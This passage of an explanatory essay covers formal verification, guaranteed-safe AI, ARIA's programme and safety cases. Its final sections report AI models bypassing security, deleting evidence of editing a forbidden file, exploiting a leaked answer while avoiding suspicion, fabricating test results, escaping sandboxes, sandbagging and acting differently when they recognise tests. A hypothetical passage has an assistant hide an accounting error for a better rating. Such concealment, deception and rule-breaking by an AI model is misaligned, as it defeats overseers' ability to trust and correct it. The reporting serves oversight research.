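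Tegmark has since put more emphasis on having AI systems write verified code directly. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that when people supplied only the specification, AI systems produced code and a valid proof in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures are a year old, and current models probably do better. This approach doesn't require anyone to understand a network, but it needs a specification, which nobody has for most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

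### Replacing attention heads with programs

A transformer can also keep most of its learned weights while programs replace some of its parts. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), Hayes, Li and Andreas had language models write Python programs that imitate attention heads in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. The programs could replace a substantial fraction of the heads with a moderate loss in performance, but they only had to match the heads approximately.

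In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, the independent researcher Neel Somani required exact agreement on a fixed set of prompts. The aim was a circuit that a solver could check, and solvers work best when a calculation consists of straight-line pieces. An ordinary transformer has several steps that don't fit this form:

- The softmax function, which turns attention scores into proportions, uses exponentials. Somani replaced it with sparsemax, which is made of straight-line pieces and gives many tokens exactly zero attention.
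- The function inside each MLP is curved. Somani replaced it with a version of the ReLU.
- Normalisation, the rescaling of activations before each layer, divides by a standard deviation. Somani trained a GPT-2-sized model with normalisation, then replaced all 25 instances with fixed scales during a further 5,000 training steps.
- Attention multiplies activations by other activations. Somani replaced two of the 144 heads with programs that decide where to attend from the tokens and their positions alone.

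Removing normalisation raised the model's loss by only 0.0087. With the new attention and MLP functions and the two programs included, the loss was 3.241, compared with 3.134 for an ordinary model trained the same way. On average, the altered model therefore gives the correct next token a probability about 10% lower.

The verified circuit closes quotation marks and has three edges. The text feeds into the first MLP, the MLP feeds into one of the program heads, and that head feeds into the scores for the two closing marks. The string circuit that Gao and colleagues found has the same overall form. Somani's programs checked four properties of the verified circuit on 1,280 prompts, half with single and half with double quotation marks.

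| Property | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit chooses the same closing mark as a reference program | All 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | Changing irrelevant content doesn't change the choice | All 1,280 prompts |
| Edge necessity | For every edge, there is a prompt on which deleting it changes the choice | 640 such prompts for each edge |
| Robustness | Changing each final activation by up to 0.01 doesn't change the choice | All 1,280 prompts; the least robust tolerates 0.015 |

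The robustness check is simple because there is no normalisation before the scores. The score of a mark $t$ is $u_t \cdot r + b_t$, where $r$ is the list of final activations and $u_t$ a list of weights. If the right mark $y$ leads the wrong mark $t$ by $m$, changing every activation by up to $\epsilon$ can't reverse the order as long as

$$m > \epsilon \sum_i |u_{y,i} - u_{t,i}|.$$

The programs also made the other checks much faster. The prompt determines which token the head attends to, so once the prompt is known, the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic. Checking all 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds. An earlier encoding had taken about eight minutes just to set up a single prompt.

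### What the proof covers

The proof covers the circuit with the rest of the altered model switched off. The full altered model also chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts, but Somani established this by running it. The robustness result would extend the proof to the full model if the other parts changed each final activation by no more than 0.01. The actual changes are almost certainly larger, since activations near the output typically vary by about 0.3.

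The proof also doesn't cover prompts outside the set, and the solver found a short one on which the circuit fails. Because the set has only 1,280 prompts, anyone could check the circuit's choices by running it on each of them. Somani accepts this, and argues that the method adds value by proving properties such as robustness, which covers infinitely many possible activations. But a safety constraint needs to cover prompts that nobody has listed, and for those the circuit would need a proof like the one for binary addition.

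In a separate experiment, Somani used a solver to compare a proposed program with a stand-in for one of OpenAI's sparse quotation-mark circuits. The program had matched the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token input for which their outputs differed.

### Circuits that were almost exact

Somani built the three-edge circuit because attempts to find an exact one in the trained model had failed. The search covered two tasks, closing quotation marks and choosing between square and curly closing brackets. Each round selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them once on new prompts. If a circuit failed, the new prompts were added to the set used to select circuits in the next round.

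In the first round, the bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. In the second, it was right on 255 of 256. In the third, a quotation-mark circuit with 17 edges was right on 511 of 512. The bracket circuit finally got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model.

Both tasks require finding the opening character and producing the matching one. A simple task therefore doesn't guarantee a simple circuit in an ordinarily trained network. Somani had not yet built a verified bracket circuit at this scale by installing programs.

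### A program that the network can do without

Installing a program in a network doesn't ensure that the network relies on it. Somani first saw this in a model with about 8,000 weights, after replacing some of its heads with programs. Further training restored the model's performance, but the model could then do the task without the programs. When Somani changed the training to penalise this, another head began doing the programs' work. Somani then made the penalty stricter and replaced that head with a program too, which produced circuits that passed all four checks.

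The stricter penalty was not enough for the GPT-2-sized model. Training eventually restored the right answer on every prompt, but removing both programs didn't change any answers, so the model was reaching them by another route. Somani then found that most of this route had existed from the start. With both heads disabled, the original model was still right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so further training only had to fix the other 24.

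The final version freezes every weight outside the two program heads, which avoids creating a new route. Without the programs, the model behaves exactly as it did before this training. But the old route remains and still gives the right answer on 1,256 prompts. Like the backup heads in GPT-2, it could restore a behaviour that a developer had tried to prevent by changing the program.

### Whether such designs could match leading models

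Tegmark and Omohundro expect that replacing networks with verified code would not reduce performance. They argue that networks are powerful because they are easy to train. Gradient descent can improve a network in small steps, whereas a search through possible programs has no gradient to follow. Once training is over, this advantage no longer matters, and a program that does the same calculation could run just as fast.

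This is plausible for addition, but it assumes that people or AI systems can find a program that does what the network does and is simple enough to verify. The extraction experiments have succeeded only on small networks that perform well-defined tasks. Tegmark conjectures that AI systems will be able to export a larger share of their knowledge as they become more intelligent, but offers no measurements to support this.

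Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and call them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Much of the problem is the hardware. An Nvidia H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion when it picks out scattered ones. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring, because any weight might connect any two neurons.

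Larger sparse models were both more capable and more readable when the number of non-zero weights stayed the same. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

Limiting active neurons looks cheaper. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and found that the loss was roughly

$$1.70 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015},$$

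where $M$ is proportional to the number of neurons in each MLP and $K$ is the number allowed to be active. According to this formula, a model that cuts $K$ from 64 to 8 can make up for it with about 2.3 times as many neurons. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that highly sparse models may not have to perform worse, since mixture-of-experts models already use 8 to 64 times the usual width without a matching rise in compute.

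The comparison with mixture-of-experts models is optimistic. Their routers skip whole blocks of neurons, whereas this design must calculate the input to every neuron before picking the strongest eight. Its main model also has eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model with the same loss. All 35 models were tiny and trained only on children's stories, so nobody knows whether the formula holds for a model that writes software.

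Somani's changes only slightly reduced how well the model predicted text, which was the only measure of its general quality, but they made just one narrow behaviour checkable. Nobody has shown how much quality a model would lose if the same were done for thousands of behaviours.

Gao and colleagues suggest two less ambitious uses for sparse models. Researchers could build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the same patterns in larger ones. They could also train a sparse model to copy the internal calculations of an ordinary model on a narrow subject, such as deception or refusals. In a first experiment of this kind, they trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, the bridge carried the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the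 string with the other mark.

In this arrangement, the sparse model is an explanation of the ordinary model, which people still use. To apply to the ordinary model, a constraint proved for the sparse model would still need a bound on the residual between the two.

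## What a constraint on a network says about the world

Even a proof that left no residual would only limit the numbers a network puts out. To conclude that nobody will be hurt, you also need a specification of harm, which states exactly which outcomes count as harmful, and a world model, which describes how the network's outputs affect its surroundings. Suppose the world is in state $s$, the sensors turn that state into an input $o(s)$, and $W(s,a)$ is the set of outcomes that could follow if the system takes action $a$. If $H$ is the set of harmful outcomes, the constraint becomes

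$$W\big(s, f(o(s))\big) \cap H = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in the domain}.$$

In words, no possible consequence of the network's action is harmful. A verifier takes the set $S$ of safe outputs as given, but here engineers have to derive it from $W$ and $H$.

### From a network's output to a collision

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, do this for a car that a neural network drives along a motorway. They introduce the method with a much simpler car, which is $p$ metres from a wall. The network picks a velocity $v$, which takes effect at once, and picks again within $T$ seconds. The car never reaches the wall if every choice satisfies

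$$p + Tv > 0,$$

because each cycle then starts and ends with the car short of the wall. With $p$ at 10 metres and $T$ at half a second, the network may approach the wall at any speed below 20 metres per second.

Their full model has two cars on one straight lane, and the proof rules out a collision however long the trip lasts. A simplified version of the rule for following another car shows where the numbers come from. Let both cars travel at speed $v$. The car ahead may brake at up to $B$ at any moment, while ours may take $T$ seconds to react and can count on braking at only $b$. If our car keeps its speed until its next decision, it needs a gap of at least

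$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with $T = 1$, $b = 6$ and $B = 8$, the gap is about 49 metres. The constraint requires the network to brake whenever the gap is smaller than this. The table shows this constraint at each stage, from the camera to the injury.

| Step | What the guarantee assumes | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Road to estimated gap | The estimate is not too long | A reading of 49 metres when the gap is 40 lets the car keep its speed |
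| Estimated gap to chosen action | The network obeys the rule for every reading, and the computer runs it correctly | The car may accelerate when it should brake |
| Chosen action to motion | The car reacts within 1 second and can brake at 6 m/s² | On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs 86 metres |
| Motion to gap | The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at most, and nobody cuts in | If the car ahead hits a wall and stops dead, ours needs 105 metres |
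| Gap to harm | Hitting the car ahead is the only harm | A pedestrian steps into the road |

Only the second row is about the network. Prebet and colleagues describe three ways to secure it. A program can replace any action that breaks the rule with a fallback, or it can limit the network to permitted actions and take the one the network rates highest. A verifier can also try to prove that the network never breaks the rule. When they tried to verify two networks, they found many counterexamples. The networks had learned to drive in a simulator that differed slightly from the written specification used in the proof.

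For the first row, researchers mostly fall back on measurement. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied a network that helps aircraft stay on the centreline as they taxi. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly on 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. For each true position and lighting condition, they counted how often the network gave each possible estimate. They combined these frequencies with exact models of the controller and the aircraft's motion to calculate the probability of straying too far from the centreline. They can also bound that probability when light and dark follow each other in an unknown order. But the frequencies come from samples, so the calculation doesn't cover fog if nobody collected images in fog.

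*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses samples to bound the perception error. The bound varies with the system's state and holds with a probability the user chooses. If our car overestimates the gap by more than 3 metres on at most one reading in 1,000, it can add a 3-metre margin and keep a gap of 52 metres. With one reading a second, though, larger errors could occur three or four times an hour, and the engineers would have to work out how often those errors lead to a crash.

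The last row depends on what people mean by safe driving. David Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules under which a car never causes an accident, although others may still crash into it. The post originally concluded that cars following the rules would only have accidents if their sensors were wrong. Manheim later changed "have" to "cause", and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning. Most of these exceptions are reasonable, but someone had to think of each one, and a pedestrian who steps out illegally is still hurt.

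### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) turns this approach into a general plan for AI safety. A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and err on the side of including too many possibilities.

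Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained black-box simulator | Cause-and-effect models that AI has learned (2) or that experts have fully audited (3) | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics (4), or a specification that holds in all possible worlds (5) |
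| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges, or plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), logic that uses neural networks for some concepts (4), or AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything people might want (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or ordinary tests (1–2) | Automated searches for failures, with increasing coverage (3–7) | A known limit on what the search has missed (8), a sound bound on the failure probability (9), or a proof short enough to read (10) |

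Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The motorway proof has a verifier at level 9 and a specification at level 3. They would put a hand-made world model at level 4 or 5. That seems high for the model in this proof, since nobody has derived from physics that the car ahead will brake no harder than 8 m/s².

The verifier doesn't need to know why the AI chose an output. A program that checks the gap works whether a person, a short program or a network with a billion weights is driving. The plan therefore needs a mechanistic model of the AI's surroundings rather than of the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. But the surroundings can also be more complicated than the AI. A human body, for example, is far more complicated than many of the programs that might give medical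 advice.

People are the hardest part of the surroundings to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. The motorway model does this by limiting how hard the driver ahead can brake but allowing them to brake at any time. A wider range makes the model more trustworthy but rules out more actions. If the car ahead might stop dead, ours has to stay 105 metres behind, and if it might reverse at full speed, no gap is long enough.

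Uncertainty about the world model also weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

over $n$ steps. For a chance of one in a million per second, this gives 99.6% for an hour of driving but only 34% for 300 hours. A wrong model doesn't always cause a crash, so the true figure may be much higher. To guarantee 99.9% over 300 hours, $\epsilon$ would have to be about one in a billion.

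AI could learn the world model from data, but Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and warns that accurate predictions don't make such a model safe to act on. Errors can also enter through the observations, the planning or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI agent should learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can handle. The measured error between the two would then play the same role as the residual bound $\rho$ does for a network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formally guaranteed world models among its research goals but describes them as still challenging to construct.

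### What knowledge of the AI would add

Checking outputs works best when a safe fallback exists and the checker's world model is accurate. Without a fallback, the developer has to show in advance that the network won't choose an unsafe action, which brings back the problem of verifying the network.

A capable planner is also more likely than a random one to exploit errors in the world model. Suppose one in a million possible actions is harmful but wrongly approved by the checker. A system that proposed actions at random would rarely hit on one. A system that considers ten million actions will find about ten, and may choose one if harmful shortcuts score well on its task. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect in specifications, where a proxy for harm may stop tracking harm once a system optimises against it. Even partial knowledge of the planner's mechanism would help developers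 decide how far to trust the checker, if it showed whether the planner searches for such errors.

Mechanistic knowledge could also strengthen the perception step. Two sensors that fail independently will rarely both miss the same obstacle, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that interpretability might support a similar argument inside a single network. That argument would require showing that two detection pathways don't share a weakness, such as failing in the dark.

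Some specifications refer to the AI's internal states. Harmful advice is hard to define, so developers might instead require a chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful. To verify that, they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to physical objects. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. Their proofs did not cover the landing or a faulty transistor in the computer. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

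Manheim accepts that any such proof is conditional. He writes that nobody will prove Newton's laws, but engineers can prove that a car won't crash in a given situation if those laws hold. Dickson had already objected that an estimate is not a guarantee. The dispute is partly about words, since Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly count bounds on probability as guarantees. Their reports would still have to state the conditions as prominently as the result, because a reader who sees only "proved safe" will assume the proof applies in conditions it doesn't cover, such as a wet road.

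Dalrymple and colleagues would also check the world model while the system runs. Suppose our car detects during light braking that the road is slippery and that it can brake at only 4 m/s². Its 49-metre gap is too short at 30 m/s but long enough at 21 m/s, so a backup controller should slow the car down. The car has no guarantee until it has slowed, and it can't measure ice it hasn't reached. The guarantee depends on assumptions, which the monitor checks. This answers one critic's objection that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

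Dickson's objection about complexity is harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesis as an application, with an AI verifying that the risk from a given sequence stays below some limit. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data are also missing. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took Google years and filled 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, compares the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

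Manheim responds by asking a narrower question, which is whether a sequence resembles a known pathogen. A synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that does, even if it also refused many harmless orders. This is feasible because it needs no model of the body, but it does not cover the case Dickson started from, a dangerous virus that resembles no known pathogen. Advocates also reply that a world model only has to set true limits, not predict exactly what will happen. That works for cars, because braking has a physical maximum. Nobody knows a comparable limit on how a reader might react to a chatbot's answer, and a model that allowed for every possible reaction would forbid every answer.

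Specifications can miss harms even when the physics is simple. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a rule against false content would let it through. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most approaches to AI safety need a specification, and that writing it down lets outsiders find its gaps. They would start with narrow properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials.

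Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building up from simple hardware that is guaranteed to reveal tampering. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme on these ideas, lists the question among the problems still to solve.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has done

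The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, runs the programme on a budget of £59 million. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which checks the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to work on applications.

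ARIA has since changed much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected general-purpose models to gain the necessary abilities soon anyway. The money went to software tools for writing world models and checking proofs. ARIA then dropped a second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely.

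The results ARIA describes from the application teams are preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing AI tools with industrial partners. ARIA has also funded 22 theory projects, seven of which had closed by August 2026. Together, the 22 projects are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs.

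Guarantees are easier to get in cybersecurity, because the relevant world consists mostly of code and the hardware it runs on. The main obstacle has been the labour required. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, notes that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI is already reducing this labour. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that a four-week project with AI agents proved several security properties of the system that encrypts Signal messages, though it didn't cover the whole Signal app. When the researchers ran the same tool on old versions with known flaws, it found the flaws and the proof failed, as it should.

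Even in this area, ARIA does not rely on proofs alone. It warns in its call for proposals that a specification may be incomplete, that designers may overlook a route of attack, and that assumptions may not hold in use. A separate team will therefore try to break each verified system at the end of every eight-week cycle. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone, without tricks such as phishing, account for only 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. In November 2026, ARIA was still accepting proposals and had yet to announce the first winners.

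ARIA still hopes to move on to physical systems such as energy grids. For now, it has shifted towards the kind of problem where Dickson already thought formal verification was useful, and it has not tested his main objections.

### Stating the target

A collision is easy to define, but nobody has a definition of good behaviour for a general-purpose assistant. ARC's plan to train a model against an estimate of its failures requires such a definition. Winer asks for a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good a model's outputs, or states of the world, are. The function could be far too slow to run, because ARC would only need to estimate its value. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

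Winer doubts that any short list of rules could capture morality, so the function would have to refer to people's own judgement. One approach is corrigibility, in which the AI defers to what its users decide later. Another is indirect normativity, in which the AI relies on its guess about what an idealised version of the user would want. Winer favours a modest combination, in which the AI would keep users safe and help them learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leave hard questions to their future selves.

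The AI can influence the person who will judge it. Suppose an assistant finds a serious error in a company's accounts. If it reports the error, the owner has an unpleasant month and later rates the help 7 out of 10. If it hides the error well, the owner never finds out and rates the help 9. A function based on the owner's eventual rating would reward the cover-up. Winer wants decoupled feedback, in which an action can't raise its own score by changing the judge's mind. One could ask, for instance, what the owner would have said about the cover-up if someone had described it beforehand, but then the function has to define a fair description.

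Learning the target from people's choices has a similar problem. Someone who always takes the motorway may want to save time or may dislike traffic lights, and the choice alone doesn't reveal which. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data of most kinds would not resolve such ambiguities. They also discuss a formal game in which only the human knows the goal and the AI has to learn it by cooperating. A proof that the AI behaves well in this game would still depend on an assumption about how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

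A safety constraint requires less than Winer's function, because it needs only the set $H$ of outcomes to avoid, not a ranking of all the others. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep seeking a higher score. But for an assistant that talks to people, $H$ has to include manipulation, and defining manipulation raises the same question about the judge. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave this to collective deliberation, and ARIA has funded social scientists to study how that might work.

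Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the target recently and won't be able to test ideas about it for years. Few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider debate about what AI should aim for. In the meantime, even a perfect estimator could only estimate failures that someone has already defined.

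## How evidence from inside models is used in release decisions

A company can't prove that a large language model will stay within safe limits, but it still has to justify releasing the model. Some developers now do this with an argument made up of numbered claims, and part of the evidence for those claims comes from the model's activations.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of using a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. The argument divides one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. For a bridge, the claim that 10-tonne lorries can cross safely might depend on separate claims about the stress in the beams, the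 strength of the steel and the effect of wind.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, although no leading developer had published a safety case by January 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). One common form is the inability argument, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes as a case that the system cannot cause harm. Google DeepMind has made such a case about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The usual evidence is that the model failed difficult tests, so the argument assumes it was trying to pass. Evidence from inside the model could support that assumption.

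Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. In it, Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Claim 3 is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment (Claim 3.4). The internal evidence is in the assessment, which combines behavioural tests with analyses of activations. Other claims cover the model's ability to act covertly and the safeguards that would limit the damage if it were misaligned.

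How much a clean internal audit adds to such an argument depends on how often the audit would catch a bad model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and the audit never flags a harmless model. If it catches 60% of dangerous ones, a clean result lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95} \approx 2\%.$$

If an audit catches only 10% of dangerous models, passing it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 4.5%. To lower that chance to one in a million, the audit would have to catch about 99.998% of dangerous models. Researchers could try to measure the catch rate by planting flaws in models and auditing them, but by the $3/n$ rule they would need about 160,000 such models without a single miss, and the planted flaws would have to resemble real ones. An internal audit tested only by sampling therefore can't replace a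 behavioural claim with a much stronger one. A much stronger claim would require an argument from the mechanism that no component outside the audit's view can produce the behaviour.

### Reading activations during an audit

In April 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public. The summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that a program searched training transcripts for features active above the 99th percentile. The search found episodes in which the model used manipulation to reach a goal, bypassed security or broke rules. In one, the model needed to delete some files but had no tool to do so, so it emptied them. While it did this, a feature that researchers had labelled as guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active.

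Reviewers can use the method to decide which transcripts to read first. It can't show how many are bad, because some will always rank in the top 1%, however well the model behaves.

Researchers also used an activation verbaliser, a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. In one case described in Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the model gave itself permission to edit a forbidden file, then removed the evidence and presented the removal as innocent tidying. The verbaliser's output described the removal as a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. In another case, the model found a leaked answer and chose a confidence interval narrow enough to be useful but wide enough not to look suspicious. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that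 nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

These findings are a warning that an innocent explanation in a transcript may be false, but they do not show how often the final model will do the same thing.

Anthropic had made the process more systematic by September, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for that model describes how a Claude model, acting as an investigator, read a transcript using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that writes a description of the activations at one token. The investigator looked for places where the description differed from what the assessed model wrote, or went beyond it. Claude then sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

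In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The autoencoder's descriptions at those words included a statement that the model was inventing an experiment. In another transcript, the model supported a lonely user over months of simulated time and behaved well throughout. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the descriptions repeatedly referred to a graded exercise.

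The fabrication can be checked without internal evidence, because the session had no tool for running code. The autoencoder adds evidence that the fabrication was not an honest mistake. In the second case, the autoencoder evidence raises doubt about whether the good behaviour would continue with a real user. Anthropic concluded that the patterns matched those in earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

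This audit was unlikely to find a hidden aim that had left no trace in behaviour, because the investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. It was also limited to activations from an early version of the model, which further training could have changed before release.

Anthropic checked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities, using only behavioural evidence. A grader model read 500 transcripts from biological and chemical tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and found no clear case. Even if the grader would notice every case, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound on the sandbagging rate of 0.6% for the biological and chemical tests and 1% for the cybersecurity tests. Internal evidence would be especially useful here, because a deliberate failure can look exactly like a real one.

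### Suppressing the representation of a test

An auditor who finds that a model recognises tests can go further and ask whether the recognition changes its behaviour. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal representations of being tested and measuring the model's behaviour again, an approach that Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, regards as part of the assessment's most innovative work. A simple version of the method finds a direction $v$ of length 1 that is strong when the model treats a situation as a test. It then removes that component from the activations:

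$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, v\rangle\, v.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test conversations, and in 40 when researchers remove a component involved in recognizing tests. Removing any component may damage the model, so they should repeat the test with a random component of the same size removed instead. If that produces 15 failures, damage accounts for about 5 of the 30 extra failures and test recognition for about 25. The estimated failure rate when the model doesn't suspect a test would then be about 3.5%, rather than the 1% originally measured.

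Suppressing certain internal representations made Mythos Preview behave slightly worse. This partly supports the ordinary test results, because most of the good behaviour didn't depend on those representations. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that suppression had increased deception in Claude Opus 4.7 by more than in earlier models, which suggests that the model's ordinary test scores overstated how well it behaved.

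Auditors would like to strengthen this result into a mechanistic constraint by showing that, for every input in the domain, the output stays safe whatever value the test component takes. Test recognition could then not affect safety through that component. The experiments check this only for sampled conversations and a few settings of the component. They can also miss recognition that the model represents in some other way, or that backup components restore.

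Suppressing a model's recognition of tests is most useful when that recognition is common and doesn't appear in its output. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, Mythos Preview's activations suggested that it was considering whether it was being tested, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 also recognised tests at significant rates and that this didn't always appear in its output.

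### The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 after rating the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, interpretability research, and outside testing by the UK's AISI, Frontier Design and METR.

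One behavioural test placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep it away from other systems. The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. In a separate internal audit, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from behavioural tests, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations linked this recognition to a concrete choice. The table shows the audit figures, as quoted by cheema, beside those from the sandbox.

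| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Test recognition linked to a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Greater recognition of tests can't by itself explain why sandbox escapes became much rarer. Nearly all of the fall came between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which have almost the same recognition scores. But the newer models may react differently when they recognise a test. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took far fewer illegitimate shortcuts when given a line announcing a benchmark, while Fable 5.1 hardly changed.

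The 43% is a reason to doubt the tests, but it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave. It leaves out transcripts in which the model recognised a test but the judge model saw no link between that recognition and a choice, and it includes those in which recognition led to a harmless choice. The link is also the judge model's interpretation of the evidence. To show how the model would have behaved without recognising the test, Anthropic would have to suppress that recognition and publish the difference in behaviour, the kind of estimate that cheema found missing.

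thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes how Anthropic fitted the new model into its August argument. The company accepted that the model's greater abilities weakened Claim 3.4, along with a similar claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It kept the overall conclusion because it considered the conclusion overdetermined, meaning that the remaining evidence was enough. thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that judging each model by its difference from the last one can keep an argument alive after it has stopped being believable.

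The remaining evidence also has to be independent of the evidence that was weakened. Anthropic's experience with earlier models is reassuring only if its assessments would have exposed serious misalignment in them. If those models all had the same hidden flaw, their clean records would be misleading for the same reason as the new model's.

### What has decided releases so far

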